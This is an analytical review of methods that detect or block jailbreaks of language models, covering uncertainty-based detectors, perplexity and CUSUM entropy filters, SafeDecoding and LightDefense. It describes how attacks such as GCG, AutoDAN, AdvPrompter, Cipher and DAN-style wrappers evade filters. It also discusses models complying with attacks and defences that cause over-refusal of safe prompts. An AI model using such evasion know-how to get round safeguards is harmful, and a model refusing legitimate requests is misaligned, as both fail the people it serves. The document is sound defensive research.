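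Vicuna doesn't fit this pattern, because it was, if anything, slightly more certain after jailbreaks than after benign prompts, and it answered nearly all the jailbreaks. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training, which would leave the model with little tendency to refuse and so little conflict. The conflict explanation predicts this result, but two other models make it less convincing. By the same keyword search, Mistral answered 62% of the plainly harmful prompts and the DeepSeek model answered 94%, compared with 86% for Vicuna. If a weak tendency to refuse removes the signal, Mistral and the DeepSeek model shouldn't show it so strongly. However, the keyword search is unreliable for Mistral and Vicuna, which lack a standard refusal phrase, so it may overstate how often they complied.

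The lower quartile, average and upper quartile of DeepSeek's jailbreak scores are all 0.81, which is odd for fifty different requests. The model probably began almost every answer with the same words, in which case the score reflects that stock opening more than the request.

The jailbreaks' strange format could also explain the high scores. For each model, all 50 jailbreaks used the same wrapper around a different request. For most models, the wrapper combined a DAN-style role, random colour words scattered through the text, a request to talk in "Cipher Code" and a ban on apologies. Any model might be unsure how to start answering that. The experiment rules out the harmful topic as the cause of the uncertainty, but not the strange format, because nobody tested harmless requests inside the same wrapper.

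SENTRY finds most attacks on the Llama models but raises many false alarms. In a test on 150 answers per model, its recall (the true positive rate) ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 on the four Llama chat models. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that were successful attacks, was 0.53 to 0.76. On Vicuna, recall was 0.33.

Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Llama Guard, had a recall of only 0.02 to 0.50 on those four Llama models when judging the same ten-token openings. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more text, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would do on full answers. It is fairer to compare the score with and without the importance weights. On Llama 3 8B, the weights raised precision from 0.53 to 0.72 without lowering recall. On Llama 2 they made no difference, and on Vicuna they lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.33.

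### How much each method needs to know about attacks

SENTRY needs the least attack data. Its threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores of benign prompts, so a defender can set it without any jailbreaks. The rule therefore flags about a quarter of the benign prompts used to set it, unless the search for refusal phrases clears some of them first. However, Rubenbauer and colleagues did use attacks in designing SENTRY. They chose its similarity function partly because it separated the three kinds of prompt more widely.

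FJD needs some jailbreaks to choose its temperature, though a small sample of one type was enough on Llama 2 7B. FJD-LI and SPD both need a training set of attacks, and the size SPD needs depends on the model. With one example of each attack type, SPD caught 96.6% of attacks on Llama 2 and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 76% and flagged 23% with the same number of examples, and the error rates kept falling as Candogan and colleagues added more, up to 200 per type. Retraining takes no more than a few seconds, but it is harder to get successful examples of a new kind of attack before it does damage.

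Detectors that use less attack data depend on stronger assumptions about what attacks do. SENTRY assumes that a jailbreak raises the score, and it has no means of detecting that this assumption fails on Vicuna. FJD makes a similar assumption about first-token confidence and relies on its instruction to make it true. Because SPD learns its pattern from labelled attacks, it still works on Vicuna, but a detector trained only on GCG missed every AutoDAN prompt.

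## Second view: an attack shows as a lasting change partway through the prompt

FJD, SPD and SENTRY all need the model to begin its answer. But a model also computes a token distribution at every position of the prompt. In many optimised attacks, a plainly worded request is followed by text generated by a search program. According to the second view, the model's uncertainty rises where that text begins and stays high. A detector that tracks uncertainty through the prompt could flag an attack before the model writes anything and show roughly where the attack starts.

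The idea grew out of a simpler defence, the perplexity filter, which worked well against the first optimised attacks and badly against their successors.

### Perplexity filters and the attacks that got past them

GCG's objective doesn't reward readable text, so language models assign its suffixes very low probability. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) ran about 1,400 GCG prompts through GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All exceeded 200, excluding prompts whose suffix was still GCG's initial row of exclamation marks.

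Among roughly 175,000 benign prompts, Alon and Kamfonas found some with ten times the perplexity of the attacks, typically short phrases, code, mathematics, misspelled English or text in other languages. They trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, because GCG prompts are long and the benign prompts with the highest perplexity were mostly short. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set, but none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, which have about the same perplexity as ordinary prose.

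*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) compares two filters that use the defended model's own token probabilities. The global filter averages the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the average is too high. The windowed filter splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk's average is too high. The windowed filter helps when a short attack follows a long ordinary text. If 180 ordinary tokens average 2 and 20 gibberish tokens average 8, the whole prompt averages only 2.6, but a window inside the gibberish still averages 8.

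Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so they needed no attacks to choose it. The windowed filter then caught every GCG prompt on all five models, and the global filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others. But the filters also flagged everyday requests from AlpacaEval, on average 6% for the global filter and 9% for the windowed one, with rates as high as 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many false alarms to justify refusing flagged prompts outright. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) nonetheless recommended perplexity filters for their low false positive rate, on the grounds that legitimate prompts are rarely improbable, though neither set of measurements from 2023 really supports that.

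There was more reason for optimism about defending against attackers who try to evade the filter. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's objective, so that the search had to find a suffix that was both effective and unsurprising. With a weight of 0.1 on the new term, almost all the suffixes got past the global filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one, and at that weight the attack succeeded about as often as no attack. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised its success rate from 32% to 52% and made it harder to catch. Still, the search had trouble meeting both aims, and it was unclear whether any search could.

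AutoDAN starts from fluent text, and AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write the suffix. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, prompt perplexity detected GCG attacks well, but its AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.82 on AutoDAN and 0.34 to 0.69 on AdvPrompter.

Cipher evades the filter because its prompts are more predictable than normal ones, and the filter's AUROC was 0.03 or less on all six models. Reversing the filter would catch Cipher but miss GCG. Flagging both unusually predictable and unusually unpredictable prompts would catch both attacks, but it would still miss hand-written jailbreaks, which are about as predictable as normal prompts.

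Perplexity filters still have some use against gibberish. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one on emails in which an attacker had hidden instructions for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The filter caught 75% of the malicious emails from an attack that produces unreadable text on the Flash model, with no false alarms, and 68% on the Pro model, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It did poorly against readable attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues also warned that there might be no single threshold that suits emails containing code, web addresses or mathematics.

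One response was to judge each token by its perplexity and context, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) did in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. Their method shows where an attack is in the prompt as well as whether there is one. The next method also works token by token, but it adds up evidence as it moves through the prompt.

### CPD Online: a running total of entropy

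*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents CPD Online. The method borrows from change-point detection, the branch of statistics that detects when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. It measures the entropy of the token distribution at each position of the user's prompt.

Entropy measures how open the choice of next token was before it appeared, while negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the token that came next was. If ten continuations are equally likely, entropy is high whichever one the user typed. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that an attacker might favour high-entropy positions because a search there has more tokens to choose from without losing fluency.

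What counts as high entropy depends on the model and on the text that comes before the user's message. CPD takes its standard of comparison from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. From the entropies $H^{\text{sys}}_i$ at the system prompt's tokens it computes a baseline and a scale:

$$\hat\mu_0 = \text{median}(H^{\text{sys}}_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \cdot \text{median}\left(\left|H^{\text{sys}}_i - \hat\mu_0\right|\right)$$

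The second median is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a token's entropy from the baseline. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Medians work well here because a few very uncertain tokens in the system prompt, which could shift a mean substantially, hardly change them.

Each entropy in the user's message then becomes a standardised value, the number of scale units above or below the baseline:

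$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

CPD adds these values up with a procedure called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. The total starts at zero and can never fall below it:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

The slack $k$ is a constant subtracted at every step so that small excesses don't build up. It is zero in the main experiments. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$, and the estimated start of the attack is the token after the last one where $W_t$ was zero.

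Suppose the baseline is 2.0, the scale is 0.8, the slack is 0 and the threshold is 3. A six-token message might go like this:

| Token | Entropy | Standardised value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.68 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.72 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.20 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

The total passes 3 at token 6, which triggers the alarm. It was last zero at token 2, so the estimated start of the change is token 3. The largest standardised value for any single token is 1.5, so a detector with a threshold of 3 on individual tokens would not have raised an alarm. With a slack of 0.5, the total would have reached only 2.1 by token 6, so there would have been no alarm yet.

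Real thresholds are much higher: Alshaalan and Rodrigues illustrate the method on Llama 2 7B with a threshold of 43.9. If the total starts at zero, a text whose entropy averages one scale unit above the baseline would need 44 tokens to set off the alarm, and a 20-token suffix would have to average about 2.2 units above the baseline. In their plots, the total rises abruptly after a GCG suffix begins and more slowly for the fluent attacks.

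In the example of a fluent attack, the AdvPrompter suffix follows a harmful request and looks like the code for embedding a web image, complete with a long file number. The text as a whole is fairly predictable to a model trained on many such links, but the next digit isn't, so the model's entropy stays high throughout the number. "Fluent" here means predictable enough for a model, though a person would still notice something strange.

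### A benchmark on which perplexity is no help

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built their test so that global perplexity would fail. For each of six models, they assembled 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix, and 1,012 benign prompts. Half the benign prompts came from TyDiQA, which contains questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, which contains varied instructions. They sampled the benign prompts so that their perplexities had the same spread as those of three fluent attacks.

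The attacks were 200 from GCG, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST (which builds a suffix by keeping the best few candidates at each step), and 200 each from two methods known as AutoDAN. The one called AutoDAN here writes a suffix from left to right, one token at a time. The other, called AutoDAN-HGA here, is a version of the genetic algorithm that other work, including the FJD experiments, calls AutoDAN.

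The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so 0.67 is the baseline. Global perplexity had an F1 of exactly 0.67 on every model, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. Windowed perplexity is a stronger competitor, and its results use the best window for each model out of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens.

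| Model | F1: CPD | F1: windowed perplexity | AUROC: CPD | AUROC: windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

CPD is clearly better on the two Llama models and probably on the larger Qwen, but its lead on the other models is small. The scores are averages over five splits of the data, and on the Vicuna and Qwen models the standard deviation of CPD's F1 across splits was 0.08 to 0.11, which is larger than its lead on any of them. CPD's lead grows when benign prompts are more unusual. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues resampled the benign prompts to aim for three times the perplexity of the attacks and retuned the thresholds, CPD's average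 F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.82, while windowed perplexity's fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

CPD also scored higher than SPD, the classifier that reads the first five positions of the answer, in a side comparison. Its F1 was 0.82 against SPD's 0.78 on one set of Llama 2 prompts, and 0.98 against 0.90 on attack data that SPD's developers had released. Neither set is the main benchmark, and the paper presents the result only as supporting evidence.

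They describe CPD as training-free, which is true in that it fits no classifier. However, they chose the threshold $h$ to maximise F1 on data that contained attacks from all five families, so a defender would also need examples of the attacks to get these scores.

The slack also affected the results. A value of −0.5 improved F1 on all six models, most of all on Vicuna 7B, where it rose from 0.77 to 0.85. With a slack of 0.5, CPD scored below windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep zero as their main setting because a negative slack falls outside the classical method. A negative slack is also an odd choice because, at −0.5, a token exactly at the baseline adds half a point to the total, so any sufficiently long prompt will eventually be flagged. The improvement may have come from correcting a baseline that Vicuna's system prompt sets too high. It may also have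 come from the attacks in the benchmark tending to be longer than the benign prompts, in which case CPD is partly measuring length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the two groups on perplexity, not length, so the results don't rule out either explanation.

### Where the alarm sounds

On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts CPD flagged were attacks that it flagged inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign. It never flagged an attack during the harmful request itself. With windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of alarms fell entirely within the suffix, depending on the window. Many of the rest were false alarms on benign prompts, and many came from windows that covered parts of both the request and the suffix.

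Every correct alarm fell inside a suffix, so 79.6% is also CPD's precision. That precision and an F1 of 0.82 imply that CPD caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks that the detector can locate the suffix. The suffix always comes after the request, which is usually about a dozen words long, and the total is very unlikely to reach the threshold of 43.9 that early. Any alarm that a slow detector raises on this benchmark will therefore come inside the suffix. The figure also describes where the alarm was raised, which can be many tokens after the estimated start. The accuracy of that estimate would matter more to a defender who wants to remove the suffix and answer the rest of the prompt.

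### Attacks the threshold was not tuned on

SPD failed badly when its training attacks and test attacks came from different families. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD on unseen families by leaving out one family at a time, tuning the threshold on the others and testing on the missing one together with benign prompts. With zero slack, CPD's average F1 was 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47 for pools of three, four and five families. The best windowed filter scored 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48, so CPD no longer led. With a slack of −0.5, CPD regained a lead of 0.02 to 0.03, and the paper's statement that the same trend holds for unseen attacks is based on this setting.

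Much of the drop in F1 from about 0.8 to below 0.5 probably comes from how F1 is calculated, because a single family supplies only 100 to 312 attacks. If a detector catches 84% of 200 attacks and flags 22% of 1,012 benign prompts, the same rates as before, its F1 is 0.57 because false alarms outnumber the attacks it catches. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, and CPD's stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 at a slack of −0.5. CPD therefore seems to rank unfamiliar attacks about as well as familiar ones, unlike SPD. Windowed perplexity does too, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, but this test favoured it by using the best window for each model and missing family, which a defender could not choose in advance.

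### Is entropy the right signal?

CPD differs from a windowed perplexity filter in two respects. It accumulates evidence instead of looking for one bad stretch, and it uses entropy instead of negative log-likelihood. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two on Llama 2 7B by trying all four combinations, with a window of one token for the versions without CUSUM:

| Method | F1: negative log-likelihood | F1: entropy | AUROC: negative log-likelihood | AUROC: entropy |
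|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Accumulation raises F1 by 0.14 with one signal and 0.12 with the other. Switching from negative log-likelihood to entropy lowers F1 in both rows. The best detector in the paper is therefore a CUSUM on negative log-likelihood, the old perplexity signal. The published method, which uses entropy, is second best.

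Negative log-likelihood works so well on a benchmark designed to make perplexity useless because the benchmark equalises only the average over a whole prompt, and two prompts with the same average can have very different values along the way. For example, a benign prompt of 20 tokens that each have a negative log-likelihood of 3 has the same average as an attack with ten tokens at 1 followed by ten at 5. With a baseline of 3, a scale of 1 and no slack, the running total stays at zero throughout the benign prompt, but in the attack it stays at zero for the first ten tokens and then rises by 2 per token, to 20.

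A plausible reason entropy does worse is that it measures only how spread out the model's next-token distribution is. It equals the average negative log-likelihood of a token drawn at random from that distribution. An attacker chooses tokens for another purpose, so they will often be less likely than a random draw, and negative log-likelihood also captures that extra surprise.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that accumulation accounts for most of the gain. They argue for keeping entropy because it allows a baseline from the system prompt and negative log-likelihood does not. This argument is hard to follow, because the forward pass that gives the system prompt's entropies also gives the probability of nearly every token in it. The comparison covers only one model, and the ranking might change on others. It supports the claim that optimised suffixes cause a lasting change, but it gives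 no reason to think the change is specifically in uncertainty. The change could be described at least as well as a lasting run of somewhat surprising words.

### What CPD leaves out

In theory, for a given rate of false alarms, no other procedure has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that each one enters as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable it is after the change with how probable it was before. Token entropies depend heavily on one another, and CPD never estimates a likelihood ratio. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore treat entropy as a rule of thumb and don't claim that their detector is optimal.

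They also limit CPD to optimised suffixes at the end of a user's prompt. Attacks that come before the request, or are hidden in a web page or email that the model retrieves, would need further work. Hand-written role-play is a more basic difficulty, because it may be in one style throughout, with no change to detect. CPD also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold, and a sample of benign prompts like those it will receive in use. They suggest using it mainly as a lightweight first stage that decides which prompts go to a safety classifier such as Llama Guard. They expect that attackers may learn to write suffixes that barely change the entropy.

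## Third view: harmful prompts make the model more certain, and its output can be shifted towards refusal

LightDefense treats low uncertainty as a sign of an attack, unlike FJD, SENTRY and CPD, which look for high uncertainty. Yang and colleagues report that a model's uncertainty about a prompt falls as the prompt becomes more harmful, which is the reverse of what the first view predicts. LightDefense also uses its uncertainty score to set how strongly it pushes the model's answer towards a refusal, whereas the other three methods flag a prompt and leave the next step to the developer.

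Shifting the output towards refusal is a separate idea from scoring the model's certainty, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Shifting came first, in a method that doesn't measure uncertainty.

### SafeDecoding: bringing back the refusal

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that models under attack still assign some probability to refusals. When Vicuna 7B received a GCG prompt, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, also ranked near the top. A model that always picks its most probable token will therefore comply.

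To find out which tokens to promote, Xu and colleagues train a second copy of the model, which they call the expert. They collect the model's own answers to 36 harmful requests and use GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. This gives at most 72 examples, and the training takes less than a minute. Both copies then process the user's prompt. For each of the first two tokens of the answer, SafeDecoding scores a candidate token $x$ as

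$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's and $\alpha$ is the strength. Only tokens near the top of both models' lists are candidates. A strength of 1 would give the expert's own probabilities. Xu and colleagues use 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two models. With invented probabilities, the scores look like this:

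| Prompt | Token | Original model | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Sure | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Jailbreak | Sorry | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Harmless | To | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Harmless | Sorry | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

"Sorry" overtakes "Sure" for the jailbreak because the models' probabilities differ. Their probabilities are mostly similar for the harmless prompt, so "To" keeps the highest score. The software in these experiments always picked the token with the highest score, so it didn't matter that a score of −1.00 is not a probability. The original model alone generates the tokens from the third onwards.

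The expert also refuses many harmless requests, so it would be a poor replacement for the original model. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary requests scored out of ten, Vicuna scored 6.70 without a defence, 3.46 with the expert alone and 6.63 with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding is weaker on a model without safety training. On Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama 2, an attack called DeepInception succeeded every time with or without SafeDecoding.

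### LightDefense replaces the expert with a fixed direction

SafeDecoding has to run two models side by side for the first two tokens. Yang and colleagues wanted a defence that runs only the target model, so they replaced the expert model with a list of numbers calculated in advance.

They began with 26 harmful reference prompts, two for each of 13 categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. The target model generated answers to each, and GPT-4 helped select one refusal and one answer that complied. Yang and colleagues then averaged the token distributions over the first few tokens of the refusals, which gave $P^+$, and did the same for the compliant answers, which gave $P^-$. The difference between the two is what they call the safety-oriented direction:

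$$D(x) = P^+(x) - P^-(x)$$

In the paper's illustration, "Sorry" has a probability of 91.0% in the refusals and 1.9% in the compliant answers, so its value is +89.1 points. "Sure" has probabilities of 0.9% and 92.0%, so its value is −91.1 points. "No" has a value of +2.0 points.

To check this idea, they reduced the opening distributions of many answers to two dimensions and plotted them. A straight line separated most of the safe answers from the unsafe ones. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening words largely determined whether models of this generation refused.

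When a user sends a prompt, LightDefense takes the four tokens the model considers most probable and the four with the highest values of $D$. Together these make a candidate set of four to eight tokens, depending on the overlap. SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that both of its lists contain, but LightDefense keeps tokens from either list, so a refusal is always available even if the attack has pushed it far down the model's own ranking. The new probabilities are

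$$\bar P(x) = \text{softmax}\big(P(x) + \alpha D(x)\big)$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability and $\alpha$ is again the strength. LightDefense applies this to the first three tokens, and normal generation follows.

The choice of reference prompts matters somewhat. When all 26 came from a single category, either illegal activity or pornography, the attack success rate on one test rose from 4% to 10%. Adding a third and fourth prompt per category made no difference. Some of the reference prompts are surprisingly mild, such as "Do I have COVID-19?" and a question about which stocks to buy. Yang and colleagues expect any well-aligned model to reject all 26, so the direction includes the openings of refusals to give medical and financial advice.

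### Measuring uncertainty by rewording the prompt

Shifting the output towards refusal by the same strength for every prompt would make the model refuse many harmless requests. LightDefense therefore sets the strength from an uncertainty score. Unlike the token-level measures in the first two views, this score is based on comparing whole answers and doesn't use token probabilities.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed the score in *SPUQ* to make a model's confidence match how often the model is right. On average, it halved the mismatch. The method changes the prompt slightly by paraphrasing it, adding meaningless tokens or altering the system message, and it may also change the temperature. The model answers every version, which requires more computation. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), sampling the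 same prompt many times mainly measures the randomness of the output, while varying the prompt also measures how stable the prediction is.

LightDefense compares one answer, $Y_j$, with each of the others:

$$UQ = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} s(Y_j, Y_i)\, w_i}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two answers and every weight $w_i$ is 1, so the uncertainty is one minus the average similarity. If three other answers have similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.74 to the first, the average is 0.68 and the uncertainty is 0.32. If the similarities are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.22, the uncertainty is 0.76. Yang and colleagues don't report how many versions of the prompt they used or how they measured similarity.

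They rated prompts of varying harmfulness with the Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. These ratings correlated with the uncertainty score at −0.86. They suggest that harmful prompts use specific, unambiguous language, which leaves the model less room to vary its answer.

They then looked for the threshold that separated harmful from harmless prompts with the highest F1, which was 0.67 in their plot. At that threshold, the score identified 94.08% of the harmful prompts in the test data and wrongly flagged 7.93% of the harmless ones. However, they used a threshold of 0.6 in the experiments with the full defence. A lower threshold flags fewer prompts, so those two rates don't describe the defence as they ran it.

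### A strength that works like a switch

LightDefense leaves the answer alone, with a strength of zero, when the uncertainty score is above the threshold $\tau$. When the score is at or below the threshold, the strength is

$$\alpha = \beta \exp(\tau - UQ)$$

with $\beta = 4$ and $\tau = 0.6$. Yang and colleagues describe the strength as adapting to each prompt, but its range is narrow once the defence is on:

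| Uncertainty score | Strength |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4.00 |
| 0.45 | 4.65 |
| 0.32 | 5.29 |
| 0 | 7.29 |

A change of 0.01 at the threshold takes the strength from 0 to 4, and the rest of the range adds only 3.29. Going from 4 to 7 affects the output even less than these numbers suggest. Suppose the model gives "Sure" 89%, "No" 8% and "Sorry" 1.8%, as in the illustration, and these are the only candidates. With the values of $D$ given above, the formula raises "Sorry" to 96.7% at a strength of 4 and to 99.8% at the maximum, so in practice the model refuses in both cases.

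In LightDefense's tuning experiments, results on Vicuna hardly changed once $\beta$ was at least 3, but the choice of threshold was critical. LightDefense is therefore close to a detector with a built-in refusal, and its success depends mostly on whether a prompt scores above or below the 0.6 threshold.

One worked example doesn't match the formula. For a prompt with an uncertainty score of 0.32, Yang and colleagues give a strength of 5.51, but the formula gives 5.29, or 5.68 with the threshold of 0.67. The printed number equals $4e^{0.32}$, which would result from a threshold of 0.64 or from using the score itself as the exponent. The different threshold would be harmless. Using the score as the exponent would make the defence stronger as uncertainty rises, contrary to its purpose, but the range is so narrow that the effect on the answers would be small.

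### Two formulas that are not equivalent

A more serious problem concerns the shift itself. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Yang and colleagues follow the softmax formula with a second one, which they present as equivalent:

$$\bar P(x) \propto P(x) \left(\frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Written out, the softmax formula gives

$$\bar P(x) \propto e^{P(x)}\, e^{\alpha\,(P^+(x) - P^-(x))}$$

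which is a different function. The two agree only if logarithms replace all three probabilities, so that the input to the softmax is $\ln P + \alpha\,(\ln P^+ - \ln P^-)$.

The difference is easiest to see at a strength of 0, when the defence should leave the model alone. The ratio formula does so, apart from dropping the tokens outside the candidate set. The softmax formula doesn't, because it treats probabilities as if they were logits. Logits can differ by 10 or more, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so no token can come out more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as another. For the same three candidates as before:

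| Token | Model's own probability | Softmax formula, strength 0 | Ratio formula, strength 0 | Softmax formula, strength 4 | Ratio formula, strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 89% | 53.7% | 90.1% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |
| No | 8% | 23.9% | 8.1% | 3.2% | below 0.001% |
| Sorry | 1.8% | 22.4% | 1.8% | 96.7% | above 99.999% |

The distortion is worse with more candidates. For example, the model might be almost certain to begin its answer to a harmless prompt with "To", with a full set of eight candidates, four of them from the safety list. At a strength of 0, the softmax formula, taken literally, gives "To" a probability of about 28% and the four safety tokens about 41% combined. If the software sampled tokens from this distribution, a large share of answers to harmless prompts would begin like refusals.

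The reported results rule that out, since Vicuna with LightDefense still answered 96.2% of harmless test prompts. The software may always pick the most probable token, in which case the flattening has no effect because the tokens stay in the same order. It may also skip the adjustment when the strength is 0, or use log-probabilities. In any of these cases, the mismatch would be an error in the write-up rather than in the defence, but a developer who copied the softmax formula and sampled from it would get a much worse system than the one tested.

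With the illustrated values and a strength of 4, the literal formula would make every reply to a flagged prompt begin with a refusal, however high a probability the model originally gave "Sure". The direction gives "Sorry" a lead of 7.2 over "Sure" before the softmax, and the model's own probabilities can reduce that lead by at most 1. The ratio formula gives those probabilities more influence in principle, but it multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by about $6 \times 10^{14}$, so the outcome would usually be the same. The real direction is probably less one-sided than the illustration, because refusals start in several ways and share the probability between them.

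### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Yang and colleagues tested LightDefense on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B with five attacks, none of them designed to get around LightDefense. The tests of FJD and SPD also used three of these attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The other two are DeepInception, which hides the request in a story within a story, and SAP30, a set of attack prompts that a language model wrote from human examples.

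They also used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts are worded like dangerous requests, so they show whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. Each cell below gives the result without a defence, then with SafeDecoding, then with LightDefense.

| Test | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 100% / 4% / 0% | 32% / 0% / 0% |
| AutoDAN success | 88% / 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% / 0% |
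| PAIR success | 88% / 4% / 0% | 18% / 4% / 0% |
| DeepInception success | 100% / 0% / 0% | 10% / 0% / 0% |
| SAP30 success | 83% / 9% / 2% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| XSTest, attack success | 92% / 5% / 4% | 12% / 1% / 0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 97.8% / 92.2% / 96.2% | 98.7% / 94.5% / 97.5% |

Vicuna provides most of the evidence, because Llama 2 resisted most of the attacks even without the defence. On Vicuna, LightDefense blocked nearly all the attacks and reduced how often the model answered safe prompts by only 1.6 points. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly, with the MT-Bench score going from 6.70 to 6.68 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2.

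The lead over SafeDecoding is less certain. Xu and colleagues used 50 requests each for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, so a success rate of 4% means two prompts. Yang and colleagues' scores for SafeDecoding and the other earlier defences on the five attacks match the published SafeDecoding results to the last digit, which suggests that they reused those results instead of running the defences again. If so, the comparison mixes two sets of measurements that used different lists of refusal phrases. The two teams' average harm scores for the answers may not be comparable, because Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5, while Yang and colleagues describe using a small reward model.

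The XSTest attack success rates are also hard to interpret. The 92% rate for undefended Vicuna is hard to reconcile with the results of Xu and colleagues, who found that Vicuna complied with only 8% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and 17% of those in HEx-PHI. The two undefended figures in the XSTest row, 92% and 12%, each equal the average success rate of the five attacks on the same model. The row may therefore describe XSTest requests combined with jailbreaks, or an average over the attacks, although the figures for some of the defences don't match that average.

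The best evidence that the uncertainty score does useful work comes from an experiment without it. Yang and colleagues gave every XSTest prompt the same strength on Vicuna:

| Version of LightDefense | Attack success | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strength set by uncertainty | 4% | 96.2% |
| Fixed strength | 2% | 62.2% |

The shift alone stops the attacks, but it also makes the model refuse more than a third of the safe prompts. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, distinguishes a "safety shift", which raises refusals on all prompts, from "harmfulness discrimination", which helps the model tell harmful prompts from benign ones. The fixed direction produces a safety shift, and the uncertainty score provides the discrimination. Adding the score raised the share of safe prompts the model answered by 34 percentage points,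 while the share of attacks that got through rose by only two.

That result would be hard to get from a score that contained no information about the prompts, but it may still be somewhat optimistic. Of the four thresholds that Yang and colleagues tried on Vicuna with XSTest, 0.6 gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness, so the threshold suits the same prompts that produced the result. They also don't report the value of the fixed strength. Vicuna answered 62.2% of the safe prompts, which suggests either that the strength was below 4 or that the real direction is much weaker than the illustrated one.

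### What a low uncertainty score might mean

A prompt can be toxic without being dangerous, and vice versa. "Write an insulting poem about my idiot brother" is rude but mostly harmless, while "Can you give me a step-by-step guide to create ransomware?", one of the 26 reference prompts, is dangerous but contains no insult or threat. The Perspective API was built for comments like the first, so the correlation of −0.86 links low uncertainty to toxic wording. It supports a link to harmful intent only as far as toxic wording and harmful intent occur together in the chosen prompts, and a polite jailbreak has harmful intent without toxic wording.

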